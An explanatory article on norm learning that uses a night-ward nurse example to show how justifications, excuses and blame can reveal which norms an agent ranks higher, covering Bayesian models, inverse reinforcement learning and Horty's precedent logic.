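# Explanations, Excuses and Blame as Evidence of Which Norms Matter More

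## What a norm violation does and does not reveal

Norm learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how a robot or software agent can learn the rules of a community it has entered. Communities write down few of their rules, and seldom record which rule takes priority when two conflict. The agent has to rely on what people do, whom they criticise, and how they explain or excuse breaking a rule. Violations are hard to interpret because a person may break one rule to follow another or may break it by mistake, and the act can look the same in both cases.

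A hospital ward at night gives a small example. At 2 a.m. a nurse pushes a noisy trolley past sleeping patients to deliver medicine. She breaks "keep quiet at night" and keeps "bring urgent medicine at once". A care robot in the corridor records the time, the route, the noise and the patient who wakes up. It may have seen any of the following:

- She knew about the noise and accepted it, because the medicine mattered more.
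- She meant to take the trolley with rubber wheels and took the one next to it.
- She is on loan from a day clinic, and nobody has told her about the quiet rule.
- The ward has no quiet trolley, so she could not have brought the medicine silently.

If she knew about the noise and accepted it, she made a deliberate trade-off, which means she knowingly violated one norm to uphold another she ranks higher. If she took the wrong trolley or didn't know the rule, she made an error, which is a violation the agent did not choose. Errors result from a slip, ignorance of a fact or rule, or inability to comply. The missing trolley also counts as an error of inability, but a less clear one, because she could have left the medicine until morning. If she thought of that and went ahead anyway, she made a trade-off.

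The robot should infer something different from each. A trade-off is evidence that medicine matters more than quiet on this ward. A slip is evidence about her attention at 2 a.m., and a missing trolley is mostly evidence about the hospital's equipment.

### The terms

A norm is a rule that a community expects its members to follow and whose violation invites criticism. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) treat an instruction as a norm when enough people follow it and enough people demand that others follow it. This demand distinguishes norms from habits. People insist that others queue at the counter, but not that they put milk in their coffee, even though many people do.

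A norm conflict is a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. If the cupboard held a quiet trolley within easy reach, the nurse could have kept both rules, so her noisy delivery did not settle any conflict. Norm priority concerns which of two conflicting norms should be kept when both cannot be. A norm weight is a number for how bad it is to violate a norm, with a higher weight meaning a higher priority. Weights carry more information than priorities do. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 put medicine above quiet, and so do 0.9 and 0.1, but the two pairs differ in how much noise would be justified to avoid a minute's delay. Malle and colleagues describe a similar concept, which they call graded normative demand. English expresses it with phrases running from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and in their preliminary research people largely agreed on the order of such phrases.

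An explanation is any answer to why an agent acted as it did, whether or not it defends the act ("I'm doing the two o'clock round"). In a justification, the speaker accepts that the act was chosen and names the norm or value it upheld ("bed nine needed this straight away"). In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was wrong but denies full control, knowledge or intention ("I thought this was the quiet one"). A blame judgment is how much moral criticism an observer directs at an agent for a particular violation. The patient who woke up may blame the nurse a good deal and the ward manager not at all. People also ask different questions about an act they think was intended than about one they think was an accident.

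### Finding weights by watching

Suppose the robot hears none of this and has only the behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give a method for getting weights out of it. Someone first supplies the list of candidate norms, written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "at every moment, the ward is quiet". The learner then needs a measure of how badly a stretch of behaviour breaks each norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from the record for the remainder to satisfy the norm, with later steps counting for somewhat less. If V₁ and V₂ are these violation costs for two norms and w₁ and w₂ the weights, the total cost of the behaviour is

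w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

and an ideal norm-follower acts so as to keep the expected total as low as possible.

The learner reverses this process, inferring the weights from observed behaviour. It tries a set of weights (none negative, all summing to one) and computes how someone with those weights would behave. For technical reasons, it gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where a large β puts nearly all the probability on the best action. It compares the predicted and observed behaviour using relative entropy, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Then it adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, and repeats until little changes.

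The test used a three-by-three grid. An agent started in the bottom-left cell. One norm required it to be in a "good" cell at the top left, and another required it to stay out of a "bad" cell directly between the starting cell and the good one. Kasenberg and Scheutz generated demonstrations from four settings of the weights, ten episodes of ten steps each, and added two decoy norms that the demonstrator did not hold.

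| True weights (good cell, bad cell) | Recovered weights | What the demonstrator did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | Walked straight through the bad cell |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | Went round by the centre |
| 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | Went round by the far side |
| 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | Gave up on the good cell |

The learner found the right pattern of behaviour each time, although in the last case it misjudged what to do in some cells and gave a decoy norm a weight of 0.066. It did not find the exact weights, and could hardly have done so, because any demonstrator takes the route through the centre if they care between 1.82 and 9.5 times as much about the bad cell as about the good one. Seeing that route therefore only narrows the ratio to this range, though more varied demonstrations narrow it further.

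All of this assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally by her own norms. The algorithm builds in this assumption by treating any action she performed even once in a given situation as permissible there, and by treating all permissible actions in that situation as equally likely.

Suppose the noisy trolley on the ward makes six minutes of noise, while fetching the quiet one delays the medicine by two minutes. Ignoring the discount on later steps, the penalty is six times the weight of quiet for the noisy trolley and twice the weight of medicine for the quiet one. These penalties are equal when quiet weighs 0.25 and medicine 0.75. For nine nights the nurse fetches the quiet trolley, which fits any weight for quiet well above 0.25. On the tenth night she grabs the wrong trolley in the dark. The robot now treats both actions as "permissible", gives each a probability of one half, and infers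 that quiet weighs 0.25, the only weight at which the nurse would be indifferent between them. If her true weight was 0.5, one slip has led the robot to estimate half that. If the robot had seen only the tenth night, its estimate would have been even lower.

Kasenberg and Scheutz did not test a case like this, because their demonstrations came from their own planning algorithm, which does not make mistakes. Their model allows for bad luck, but not for a sensible nurse making a wrong choice. Moves on the grid fail one time in five, and the learner knows those odds, so a trolley that rolls the wrong way after a sensible push does not distort the inference.

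Counting how often she does each thing and treating the rare exceptions as random noise would help with a one-off slip, but not if she mixes up the two trolleys every week because they look alike in poor light.

Scheutz and Little keep this assumption in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the earlier weight-fitting method as feasible only in small domains and propose a faster learner, which they test in a simulated supermarket. The learner treats any action it observes in a given state as obligatory until it observes a different action there, and then treats both as permitted. They call this rule conservative and acknowledge that it may not match the actual norms. In the ward example, the learner would take the nurse's slip as evidence that using the noisy trolley is permitted.

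### Norms that are hard to keep

A slip lowers the weight a learner gives a norm. When a norm is difficult to comply with, the learner may miss it altogether, as happened in a simulation in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024). The agents live among apple trees beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents, including a cleaner and a farmer, follow five norms. A newcomer watches for 300 steps and considers 68 candidate norms. It becomes more confident in a norm when the others' actions are more probable with the norm in force than without it. It assumes that the others know the norms for certain and plan to comply.

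Over 13 runs, the newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, while earlier methods without such a model of other agents had needed millions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, in which the newcomer's average confidence had reached only 0.4 by the end. To pay, the farmer had to run after the cleaner, who kept moving. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this is probably why the newcomer often concluded that the duty didn't exist, when in fact the farmer had trouble meeting it. Similarly, a robot on a ward whose only quiet trolley has been broken for a month hears noise every night and may decide that nobody there minds it.

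The newcomer also made the reverse mistake of accepting a norm that nobody held. It came to believe that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaner never let the river get that dirty, so the others never broke this supposed norm. With all five norms in force, the newcomer found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were among the five. Some of the extra norms were harmless because several candidates logically implied one another.

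Malle and colleagues had given a general reason to expect this kind of problem. People who comply with a prohibition usually produce nothing to observe, and people who all do the same thing may all just want to do it. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. The queueing is more orderly and uniform than the eating, which gives an observer a clue. Malle and colleagues find the critical evidence in the behaviour's consequences. Queueing makes people wait when they would all rather order on arrival, which suggests a norm.

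Large language models still have difficulty inferring norms, even when violations are clearly marked. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated cafés and shops, each with one arbitrary hidden rule, and marked every violation with a red cross visible to all agents. After 200 steps of learning, the best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the rule. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing a false rule while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty, and gave it up only when it was penalised itself.

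*Reading the Room* (2026) reports another confusion. Newcomers that had correctly described a rule the community enforced, such as using smiley faces, still could not distinguish it from members' personal habits, such as writing in lowercase. Neither set of experiments tests which of two norms takes priority. Both test the easier task of finding a norm at all, and in NormGym the learner even sees immediately which acts the community counts as violations.

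### Values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching alone cannot separate the slips from the trade-offs, even with more time or a better algorithm. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function stands for what the person wants. In machine learning, it is the scoring rule a learning agent tries to maximise, often a weighted sum of features of its behaviour. The planner turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

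Even if the robot could predict exactly what the nurse would do in every possible situation, Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function would still fit her behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. To prove this, they choose a planner that outputs the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants. Three different pairings all fit the nurse's behaviour. She may want nothing and just happen to move as she does. She may want exactly what she does at each moment, including making the wheels squeak, and be perfect at getting it. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and be perfectly bad at getting it.

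Nobody would believe any of these of a real nurse, and the usual way to rule out silly hypotheses is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest account that fits. The paper's surprising result is that the razor fails here. Given a reasonable programming language, the three silly pairings are provably among the simplest that fit, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce them. The sensible account is probably longer because it has to spell out when and how strongly each human bias operates, though this is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible account from one in which both the wants and the planner are reversed.

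On the ward, the plausible pairings matter more than the silly ones. A colleague might believe either "she ranks medicine far above quiet and chose with care" or "she ranks quiet highly and is careless with trolleys", and both predict the same noise. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar case from poker, where one action fits two opposite aims. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confident play that he will.

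In practice one would watch Alice in other games, or see whether the nurse fetches the quiet trolley when the medicine can wait. People do interpret each other's behavior this way, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that nobody can learn these from observation alone. Kasenberg and Scheutz make a strict assumption of this kind, that the demonstrator acts optimally. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a learner with an incorrect model of how the person acts almost always infers an incorrect reward function.

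### What speech might add

For Alice, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she reaches her decision. If she works out her odds from the cards, she is after the money. We can't inspect a nurse's reasoning this way, but we can ask her why she made the noise. "Bed nine needed this straight away" points to a trade-off, while "I thought this was the quiet one" points to a slip. Her answer distinguishes the two faster than any amount of listening to the trolley would.

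Other people's words may help too. Malle and colleagues count warnings, exhortations and scolding as evidence of how strongly a community demands something. A robot that does the night round itself will also receive corrections, in which a person changes what it is doing, such as by pushing its arm or redirecting its path. Often it will also get language feedback, which is free-form comments on its behaviour from which it infers what the speaker wants.

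But speech is also behaviour, so the argument about wants and planners applies to it too. A nurse who says that bed nine needed the medicine may be reporting her reason, or she may have thought of a better one afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on people's assessments of their own rationality, because people overlook their own biases and describe their values differently when even the order of the questions changes. The robot can use the nurse's explanation to change its estimate only if it assumes something about how her words relate to her reasons. What would it have to assume about her, and how far should it then change its estimate?

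## A probabilistic model of what a stated reason adds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For each hypothesis, one takes its probability before the evidence (the prior), multiplies it by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divides by a constant that makes the results sum to one:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence)

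The robot on the ward has to estimate both whether the nurse prioritizes medicine over quiet or the reverse, and whether she made the noise by choice or by mistake. It has to estimate them together because what she says afterwards is mainly evidence about whether she chose the noise, and affects the estimate of her priority only through that. For example, "I thought this was the quiet one" suggests a mistake but doesn't mention medicine.

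### The ward in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The robot starts by giving each ranking a probability of 0.5. If the nurse puts medicine first, her delivery is noisy by choice with probability 0.8 and noisy by error with probability 0.1. If she puts quiet first, it is noisy only by error, with probability 0.2, because she reaches for the quiet trolley more often and so has more chances to take the wrong one. When asked why, a nurse who chose the noise gives a justification with probability 0.95 and an excuse with probability 0.05. After an error, she gives an excuse with probability 0.7 and a justification with probability 0.3, since some people defend a mistake rather than admit it.

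A nurse who ranks medicine above quiet would make the noise with probability 0.9, and a nurse who ranks quiet above medicine would make it with probability 0.2. Multiplying each by its prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.10, so the noise alone raises the robot's belief that medicine outranks quiet from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

Her answer then reweights the three ways the noise could have come about. Before she speaks, their weights are 0.40 (medicine first, chosen), 0.05 (medicine first, error) and 0.10 (quiet first, error). A justification multiplies these by 0.95, 0.3 and 0.3 respectively, giving 0.38, 0.015 and 0.03. The probability that she puts medicine first is now 0.395 / 0.425, or about 0.93. For an excuse, the calculation is the same but the multipliers are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.7.

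| | After the noise alone | After a justification | After an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine first, noise chosen | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Medicine first, error | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Quiet first, error | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Belief that medicine outranks quiet | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

The noise had already raised the robot's belief by 0.32, to 0.82, and the justification raises it by another 0.11. An excuse would lower it by 0.38. The change is larger for an excuse because the robot expected a justification, giving it a 77% chance. The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.82.

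An excuse takes the belief below its starting point of 0.5 because of the error rates. Even if the robot knew for certain that the nurse had made an error, it would put the belief at 0.33, because the example makes this error twice as likely for a quiet-first nurse. If the error were equally likely for both kinds of nurse, being certain of it would return the belief to 0.5.

### A nurse who always has a good reason

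Suppose she wants to avoid a reprimand and would offer a justification whatever had happened. All three weights are then multiplied by one, so their proportions don't change and the belief stays at 0.82. Her justification may well be true, but the robot would have heard it either way, and what she says is informative only to the extent that it depends on what is true.

She need not go as far as "always". What matters is how much more readily a justification follows a choice than an error. Holding the other numbers fixed and changing only her behaviour after an error gives:

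| Chance that an error draws a justification | Belief after a justification | Belief after an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the last row her answers are the same mixture after errors as after choices, so even an excuse changes nothing.

A robot that misjudges the speaker does worse than one that ignores her. If the nurse always justifies herself while the robot assumes a rate of 0.3, it will assign its conclusion a probability of 0.93 every time but be right only 82% of the time. Studies that check stated reasons against independent facts could provide a better estimate than 0.3.

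The example leaves out a nurse who puts quiet first but takes the noisy trolley because it is nearer. Her act is neither a trade-off nor an error. She has every reason to cite the medicine, and if she did, she would be truthful about having chosen the noise but not about why. If quiet-first nurses make this kind of choice with probability 0.2, and it draws a justification as often as an honest choice does, the noise alone now raises the belief to 0.69, and a justification raises it only to 0.76.

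The model could also treat the speaker's purpose as unknown. The newcomers in *Reading the Room* do something similar. For each other agent, a newcomer records which norm that agent seems to believe in and, separately, whether it is teaching or enforcing the norm, rating each as none, weak or strong. The newcomer doesn't record how one norm ranks against another.

Formal models of explanation often assume a more cooperative speaker. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) builds such a model in three stages. A literal listener hears "because X" and rules out every possible situation in which X was not a cause. A speaker anticipates this and chooses an answer by weighing how much it would help the listener achieve his goals against the effort of saying it. A more sophisticated listener then applies Bayes' rule again, weighting each possible situation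 by how likely the speaker would have been to give that answer in it. In the paper's example, Alice explains her tan by saying she was in Rome. Bob knows that being in Rome gives people a tan only when the sun shines, so he also learns that it was sunny there.

Similarly, a robot that hears "Bed nine needed this straight away" can infer, if it didn't already know, that the medicine was urgent and that the quiet trolley would have been slower. But the model infers causes and circumstances and does not represent norm weights. It also assumes that the speaker knows the facts and is perfectly cooperative. Harding and colleagues note that later work could drop both assumptions. The assumption of perfect cooperation would have to be dropped when a reprimand is possible.

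### What an excuse concedes and a justification leaves open

An excuse removes most of the evidence about how norms rank, but it is still evidence that the norm exists. "I thought this was the quiet one" makes sense only from someone who thinks she should have taken the quiet one, or at least expects others to think so. For a robot in its first week, this may be more useful than learning the ranking. If the farmer had said "I couldn't catch her", that would have corrected Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer, which often failed to recognize his duty to pay the cleaner. In terms of weights, the excuse implies that the norm's weight is above zero, but not how far above.

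A justification implies an inequality between weights. In the earlier example, which compared six minutes of noise with a two-minute delay, a nurse who sincerely says that the medicine was worth the noise must give quiet a weight below 0.25. If the patient in bed nine had been deteriorating, so that each minute of delay was five times as bad, the comparison would be between ten times the weight of medicine and six times the weight of quiet. The nurse's statement would then show only that quiet has a weight below 0.625.

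A robot that records the justification as "medicine matters more than quiet" therefore leaves out the circumstances that gave it meaning. The robot has learnt only that this delay, for this patient, was worse than this much noise. On another night, with vitamins on the trolley, the nurse could give the opposite answer even if her weights were the same. Justifications from several different nights would narrow the range of weights she might have, as varied demonstrations do.

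### Feedback as a choice

The inequality has the same form as the more familiar evidence from a person's preference between two robot behaviours. If the reward function is a weighted sum, her preference divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this idea to nearly everything a person might do to or for a robot. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice, made roughly in line with what the person wants, from a set of options that may be implicit.

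To use a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify what the person's options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the second part grounding. For example, a person can switch a robot off or do nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the rest of the planned path. Because the robot can score paths but not button presses, this lets it learn from being switched off that the person preferred the first path.

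The probability of a choice is then

P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of what the choice stands for) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all the options. Kasenberg and Scheutz give actions the same kind of probability, with cost in place of reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal description of a person whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average. Feeding it into Bayes' rule gives the robot's new belief about the reward function.

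An instruction such as "avoid the rug" stands for all the paths that keep off the rug, each with equal probability. The robot also considers what the person could have said but didn't, so it infers a little more than the instruction's literal meaning. If it is told not to go into the water, it should not simply stay put, because someone who wanted that would have said so. Jeon and colleagues point out that this treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, the theory of conversation that Harding and colleagues also build on. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) likewise describes how people ordinarily interpret one another's words as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behaviour.

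Jeon and colleagues don't list a person's account of her own past act as a kind of feedback, but one could extend their method to include it. The options would be the answers the nurse might give. A justification would count as choosing the noisy delivery over the quiet one, and an excuse as choosing the quiet delivery she meant to make. Jeon and colleagues already treat punishment similarly, as choosing what the person expected the robot to do.

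The framework is less useful for errors, which it models only through β. With β = 2, a nurse for whom quiet weighs 0.4 takes the noisy trolley about 8% of the time in the six-minute case, and less often if quiet weighs more. This suits a person who weighs two options carelessly. But the chance of grabbing the wrong trolley in the dark doesn't depend on how much the nurse values quiet, which is why the ward example gives errors their own probabilities. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) instead fits weights to a single instant of driving, so that they capture the motivations behind a dangerous or irrational manoeuvre. It therefore treats a lapse as a passing change in what the driver wants. This may be good enough for explaining the manoeuvre, but it would mislead a learner looking for lasting priorities.

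Jeon and colleagues also use the framework to choose what a robot should ask for, which is the kind of feedback from which it expects to learn most. In simulated grids, full demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. By the same measure, asking the nurse why should yield about 0.17 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Asking yields no information if she always justifies herself.

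Jeon and colleagues (NeurIPS 2020) introduced the idea of meta-choice: when a person can give several kinds of feedback, her choice among them is also evidence. In their test, a simulated person could either correct a robot's path or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, she switched it off, and a robot that took account of the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. Choosing an excuse when a justification was available is the same kind of evidence.

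As the ward example would suggest, the idea fails when people don't choose their kind of feedback for a reason. Jeon and colleagues also simulated a person who picked the kind of feedback at random, paired with a robot that assumed she had a reason for her pick. The robot's beliefs went badly wrong, and it then made poor choices. When the person did choose with some care, it mattered little if the robot misjudged how much care she took. They advise dropping the assumption for people who show little sign of choosing their feedback for a reason.

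### An agent that answers "why"

To use the nurse's answer, a robot needs an account of how answers depend on priorities. For artificial speakers, such an account exists as a working program. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent that defends its actions by referring to its rules.

In their example, a robot is shopping for a user who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has money for only one. One rule requires it to leave the shop with everything the user wants, and a higher-level rule forbids leaving with anything unpaid for. Each item left behind or stolen counts as one violation. Rules at the same level have weights and can trade off against one another, but no number of violations at a lower level can outweigh one at a higher level. The robot therefore buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

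When the user asks why something happened, the program first checks that it did happen. If the user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. The program then checks whether the robot could have acted differently. The robot could not have bought both items, and it says so when asked why it didn't. If there was an alternative, the program constructs one in which the thing asked about does not happen, and compares the rules broken in each case. When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided doing so without breaking more important rules, since buying the watch would have been just as good. When asked why it did not leave with everything, it replies that this "would have broken more important rules". The user can then ask what the robot would have done, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse.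 To answer the last question, the program lists just enough violations to make the alternative worse than what the robot did. In this example, the robot answers that taking the glasses without paying is worse than leaving without the watch.

The evaluation had 89 usable participants, recruited online. They read five transcripts in one of three versions. The first was the program's own output. The second, written by hand, said little more than that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The third had the same content as the program's output but left the rules in something close to raw logical notation. Participants rated three statements on a five-point scale.

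| Statement | Share of variance explained by version | Program's output against terse version | Program's output against raw notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 0.25 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 0.28 | p = 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| I trust the robot to obey norms in a principled way | 0.12 | p = 0.060 | p = 0.004 |

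Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that their version did better on trust than both others, but the 0.060 result supports a slightly weaker claim. The larger problem here is that participants reported only whether they felt they understood. Nobody asked them which rule the robot ranked higher, or what it would do if the watch cost less, so the study can't show that listeners learnt the robot's priorities from its answers.

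The agent never makes an excuse, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that it has acted optimally according to its rules. The program therefore has no reply when the alternative would have been better.

### Running the generator backwards

The program derives answers from priorities. A learner could instead infer the priorities from what an agent does and says. For each possible set of weights, it would work out what an agent with those weights would have done and said, then keep the sets that match what it saw and heard.

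This can be done by hand for the shop example. If the ban on stealing weighs more than the rule to bring everything, the robot buys one item, leaves the other, and says that the alternative would have broken more important rules. If the rules weigh the same, it may act the same way but will say that the alternative was no worse. If bringing everything weighs more, it steals. A listener who hears the first answer can rule out the other two cases. If the robot never errs, its purchase has already ruled out the third case, so the answer adds that the two rules do not weigh the same. The robot's answer also identifies the rules, which helps a listener who did not know them.

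The answer does not show the ratio of the weights or whether the ban is absolute. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes the kind of case that would test this, in which an agent can keep either one rule or two others. If all three rules share a level, the agent keeps the first only if its weight exceeds the sum of the other two weights. If the first is an absolute ban, the agent keeps it no matter how many lesser rules it must break.

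For people, the generator would need the missing reply, some version of "I meant to do the other thing". With that added, the learner could weigh each pair of hypotheses as

P(w, e | act, answer) ∝ P(w) × P(act, e | w) × P(answer | act, e, w)

where w is a set of weights, e records whether the act was a choice or an error, and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is the calculation from the ward with numerical weights in place of two rankings.

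A stated reason would change how the robot interprets the nurse's ten nights, from which Kasenberg and Scheutz's method estimated the weight of quiet at 0.25. If she says on the tenth night, the noisy one, that she mistook one trolley for another, and the robot has reason to believe her, the mistake explains the noise and the weight can still be well above 0.25. If she says instead that the patient in bed nine was deteriorating, the tenth night is also evidence of how much weight she gives quiet. The first nine nights then imply a weight above 0.25 and the tenth a weight below 0.625, so a weight between the two can explain all ten nights without any mistake.

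Nobody appears to have published such an inversion of the generator, although experiments have tested whether people can do something similar with blame. In slides for their 2020 paper, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz say that a long-term goal is to build agents that learn their objectives from language and behaviour and explain themselves in the same terms. The system they had built by then used a simpler method. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues let a user add a rule by saying "you must" and remove one by saying "you don't have to". The system gives each new rule priority over all the old ones. The researchers suggest that a later version might show the user what it would do with the rule at different priorities and ask which is best.

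Computation is one likely obstacle, because a learner that inverts the generator has to plan again for every set of weights it considers. On their poster, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call the planner impractical for nontrivial domains even when it runs once. Kasenberg and Scheutz had reduced this computation when learning from behaviour alone, by updating the plan one step for each adjustment of the weights instead of recomputing it. The explanation algorithm also requires every action to have a single outcome that the agent knows in advance. If outcomes depended on chance, the algorithm would have to compare many possible alternatives and would need some way to explain a bad outcome that followed a good decision.

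The last factor in the formula is the probability of each answer given the weights and the kind of act. The shopping robot's program determines this probability, but someone would have to measure it for a tired nurse facing a ward manager.

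## Logical models that turn a stated reason into a priority ordering

Courts in common-law countries publish reasons for their decisions, and later courts have to decide consistently with them. The philosopher John Horty's reason model of precedent expresses this practice in logic and derives a ranking from each published reason. The model contains no probabilities, so it doesn't require estimates such as how often a tired nurse defends a mistake. But it assumes that every stated reason is the real one.

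### From a decision to a ranking

The model describes a situation by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. In court, the sides are the plaintiff and the defendant. On the ward, they could be delivering the medicine at once on the noisy trolley and keeping quiet. Suppose that four factors matter there:

- The medicine is urgent (favours delivering).
- The round is running late (favours delivering).
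- Patients are asleep (favours quiet).
- Somebody is recovering from surgery (favours quiet).

A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A case consists of the facts, a rule that links the decision-maker's reason to an outcome, and the outcome itself. Suppose that on Monday night the medicine is urgent, the round is late and patients are asleep. The nurse takes the noisy trolley and explains that the patient in bed nine needed the medicine straight away. The facts are {urgent, late, asleep}, the rule is {urgent} → deliver, and the outcome is "deliver".

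Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, gives the formal definition of the ranking that follows from a case. Let X be the facts and R the stated reason. For any reason U on the losing side and any reason V on the winning side,

U < V if and only if U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

where < means "has lower priority than" and ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, V outranks U if V includes the stated reason and every factor in U was present. Monday's case therefore ranks {urgent} above {asleep}. It also ranks {urgent, late} above {asleep}, because a further reason to deliver can only strengthen the case for delivering. The surgery factor stays out of the ranking, because nobody was recovering from surgery that night.

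Later decisions must not contradict the ranking. On Tuesday the medicine is again urgent and patients are asleep, but one of them is recovering from surgery. A nurse who kept quiet "because people were asleep" would rank {asleep} above {urgent}, the reverse of Monday's ranking. She may keep quiet if she cites the surgery patient, since that reason was not present on Monday. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. Allowing it builds in some of the caution needed to interpret a justification when norm weights are numbers, because Monday's reason is binding only on nights when there is no new reason to keep quiet.

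The caution is limited because each factor is either present or absent. A round two minutes late and a round twenty minutes late both count as "late", although the nurse might accept the noise only when the delay is twenty minutes. Canavotto points to extensions of the model in which factors take several values.

### What the reason adds to the outcome

If Monday's nurse had given no reason, the robot would know that she delivered, but not which of the two factors in favour had decided it. It could safely conclude only that both together outweighed the patients' sleep. This ranks {urgent, late} above {asleep} but doesn't determine how {urgent} by itself compares with {asleep}.

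Horty has a separate model for decisions without reasons, called the result model. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) summarises it, a new case must come out like an old one if it has at least the same factors for that outcome and no additional factors against it. The difference shows on later nights:

| What the nurse said on Monday | Later night: urgent, on time, patients asleep | Later night: not urgent, late, patients asleep |
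|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either outcome allowed | Either outcome allowed |
| "Bed nine needed this straight away" | Must deliver | Either outcome allowed |
| "I was running late" | Either outcome allowed | Must deliver |

The facts and the noise are the same in all three rows. Only her stated reason differs, and it determines whether the robot will later wake the ward for an urgent injection or for a late delivery of vitamins. If she was actually hurrying to finish her round and mentioned bed nine because it sounded better, the robot learns the second row when it should have learnt the third, and nothing in the model checks whether the reason she gave was the real one.

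### Past decisions that conflict

As cases accumulate, their rankings combine into one ordering. Two cases conflict if one ranks U below V and the other ranks V below U. Horty's original test permits a new decision only if the collection stays free of such conflicts, which assumes that the collection had none to begin with. Canavotto calls this assumption unrealistic for courts, and it is even less realistic for a ward, where some of the recorded decisions were errors.

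Suppose Tuesday's nurse misreads the label, mistakes the urgent medicine for a routine one, and leaves it until morning. When the manager asks why, the nurse is embarrassed and says that people were asleep. The robot records the facts {urgent, asleep, surgery} and the reason {asleep}, so it now has {asleep} above {urgent} from Tuesday and {urgent} above {asleep} from Monday. The original test, if applied to this collection, would forbid every future decision because no new case can remove the conflict.

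Canavotto develops a weaker test that Horty had suggested. A new decision may leave old conflicts in place, but it must not create new ones. On Wednesday all four factors are present. The nurse may deliver, but urgency alone won't do as her reason. Tuesday's case ranks {asleep, surgery} above {urgent}, and her decision would add the reverse. If she cites urgency and lateness together, she creates no new conflict, because Tuesday's round was not late and nobody has ranked that pair below anything. By the same logic she may keep quiet if she cites both sleep and surgery. (This is Canavotto's own example with the ward's factors put in.)

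She proves that at least one decision is always permitted, however badly the past cases conflict, so a decision-maker never faces two contradictory orders. Checking every pair of opposing reasons directly would be slow. With ten factors on each side there are 2²⁰ pairs, over a million, so Canavotto derives a shorter test from two kinds of past case:

- A *defeater* of a proposed decision went the other way, for a reason that is also present now, although the reason now proposed was present then.
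- A *supporter* went the same way, for a reason that the proposed reason includes, and against at least all the opposing factors present now.

A decision is forbidden exactly when it has a defeater and no supporter. The number of comparisons is at most twice the number of past cases.

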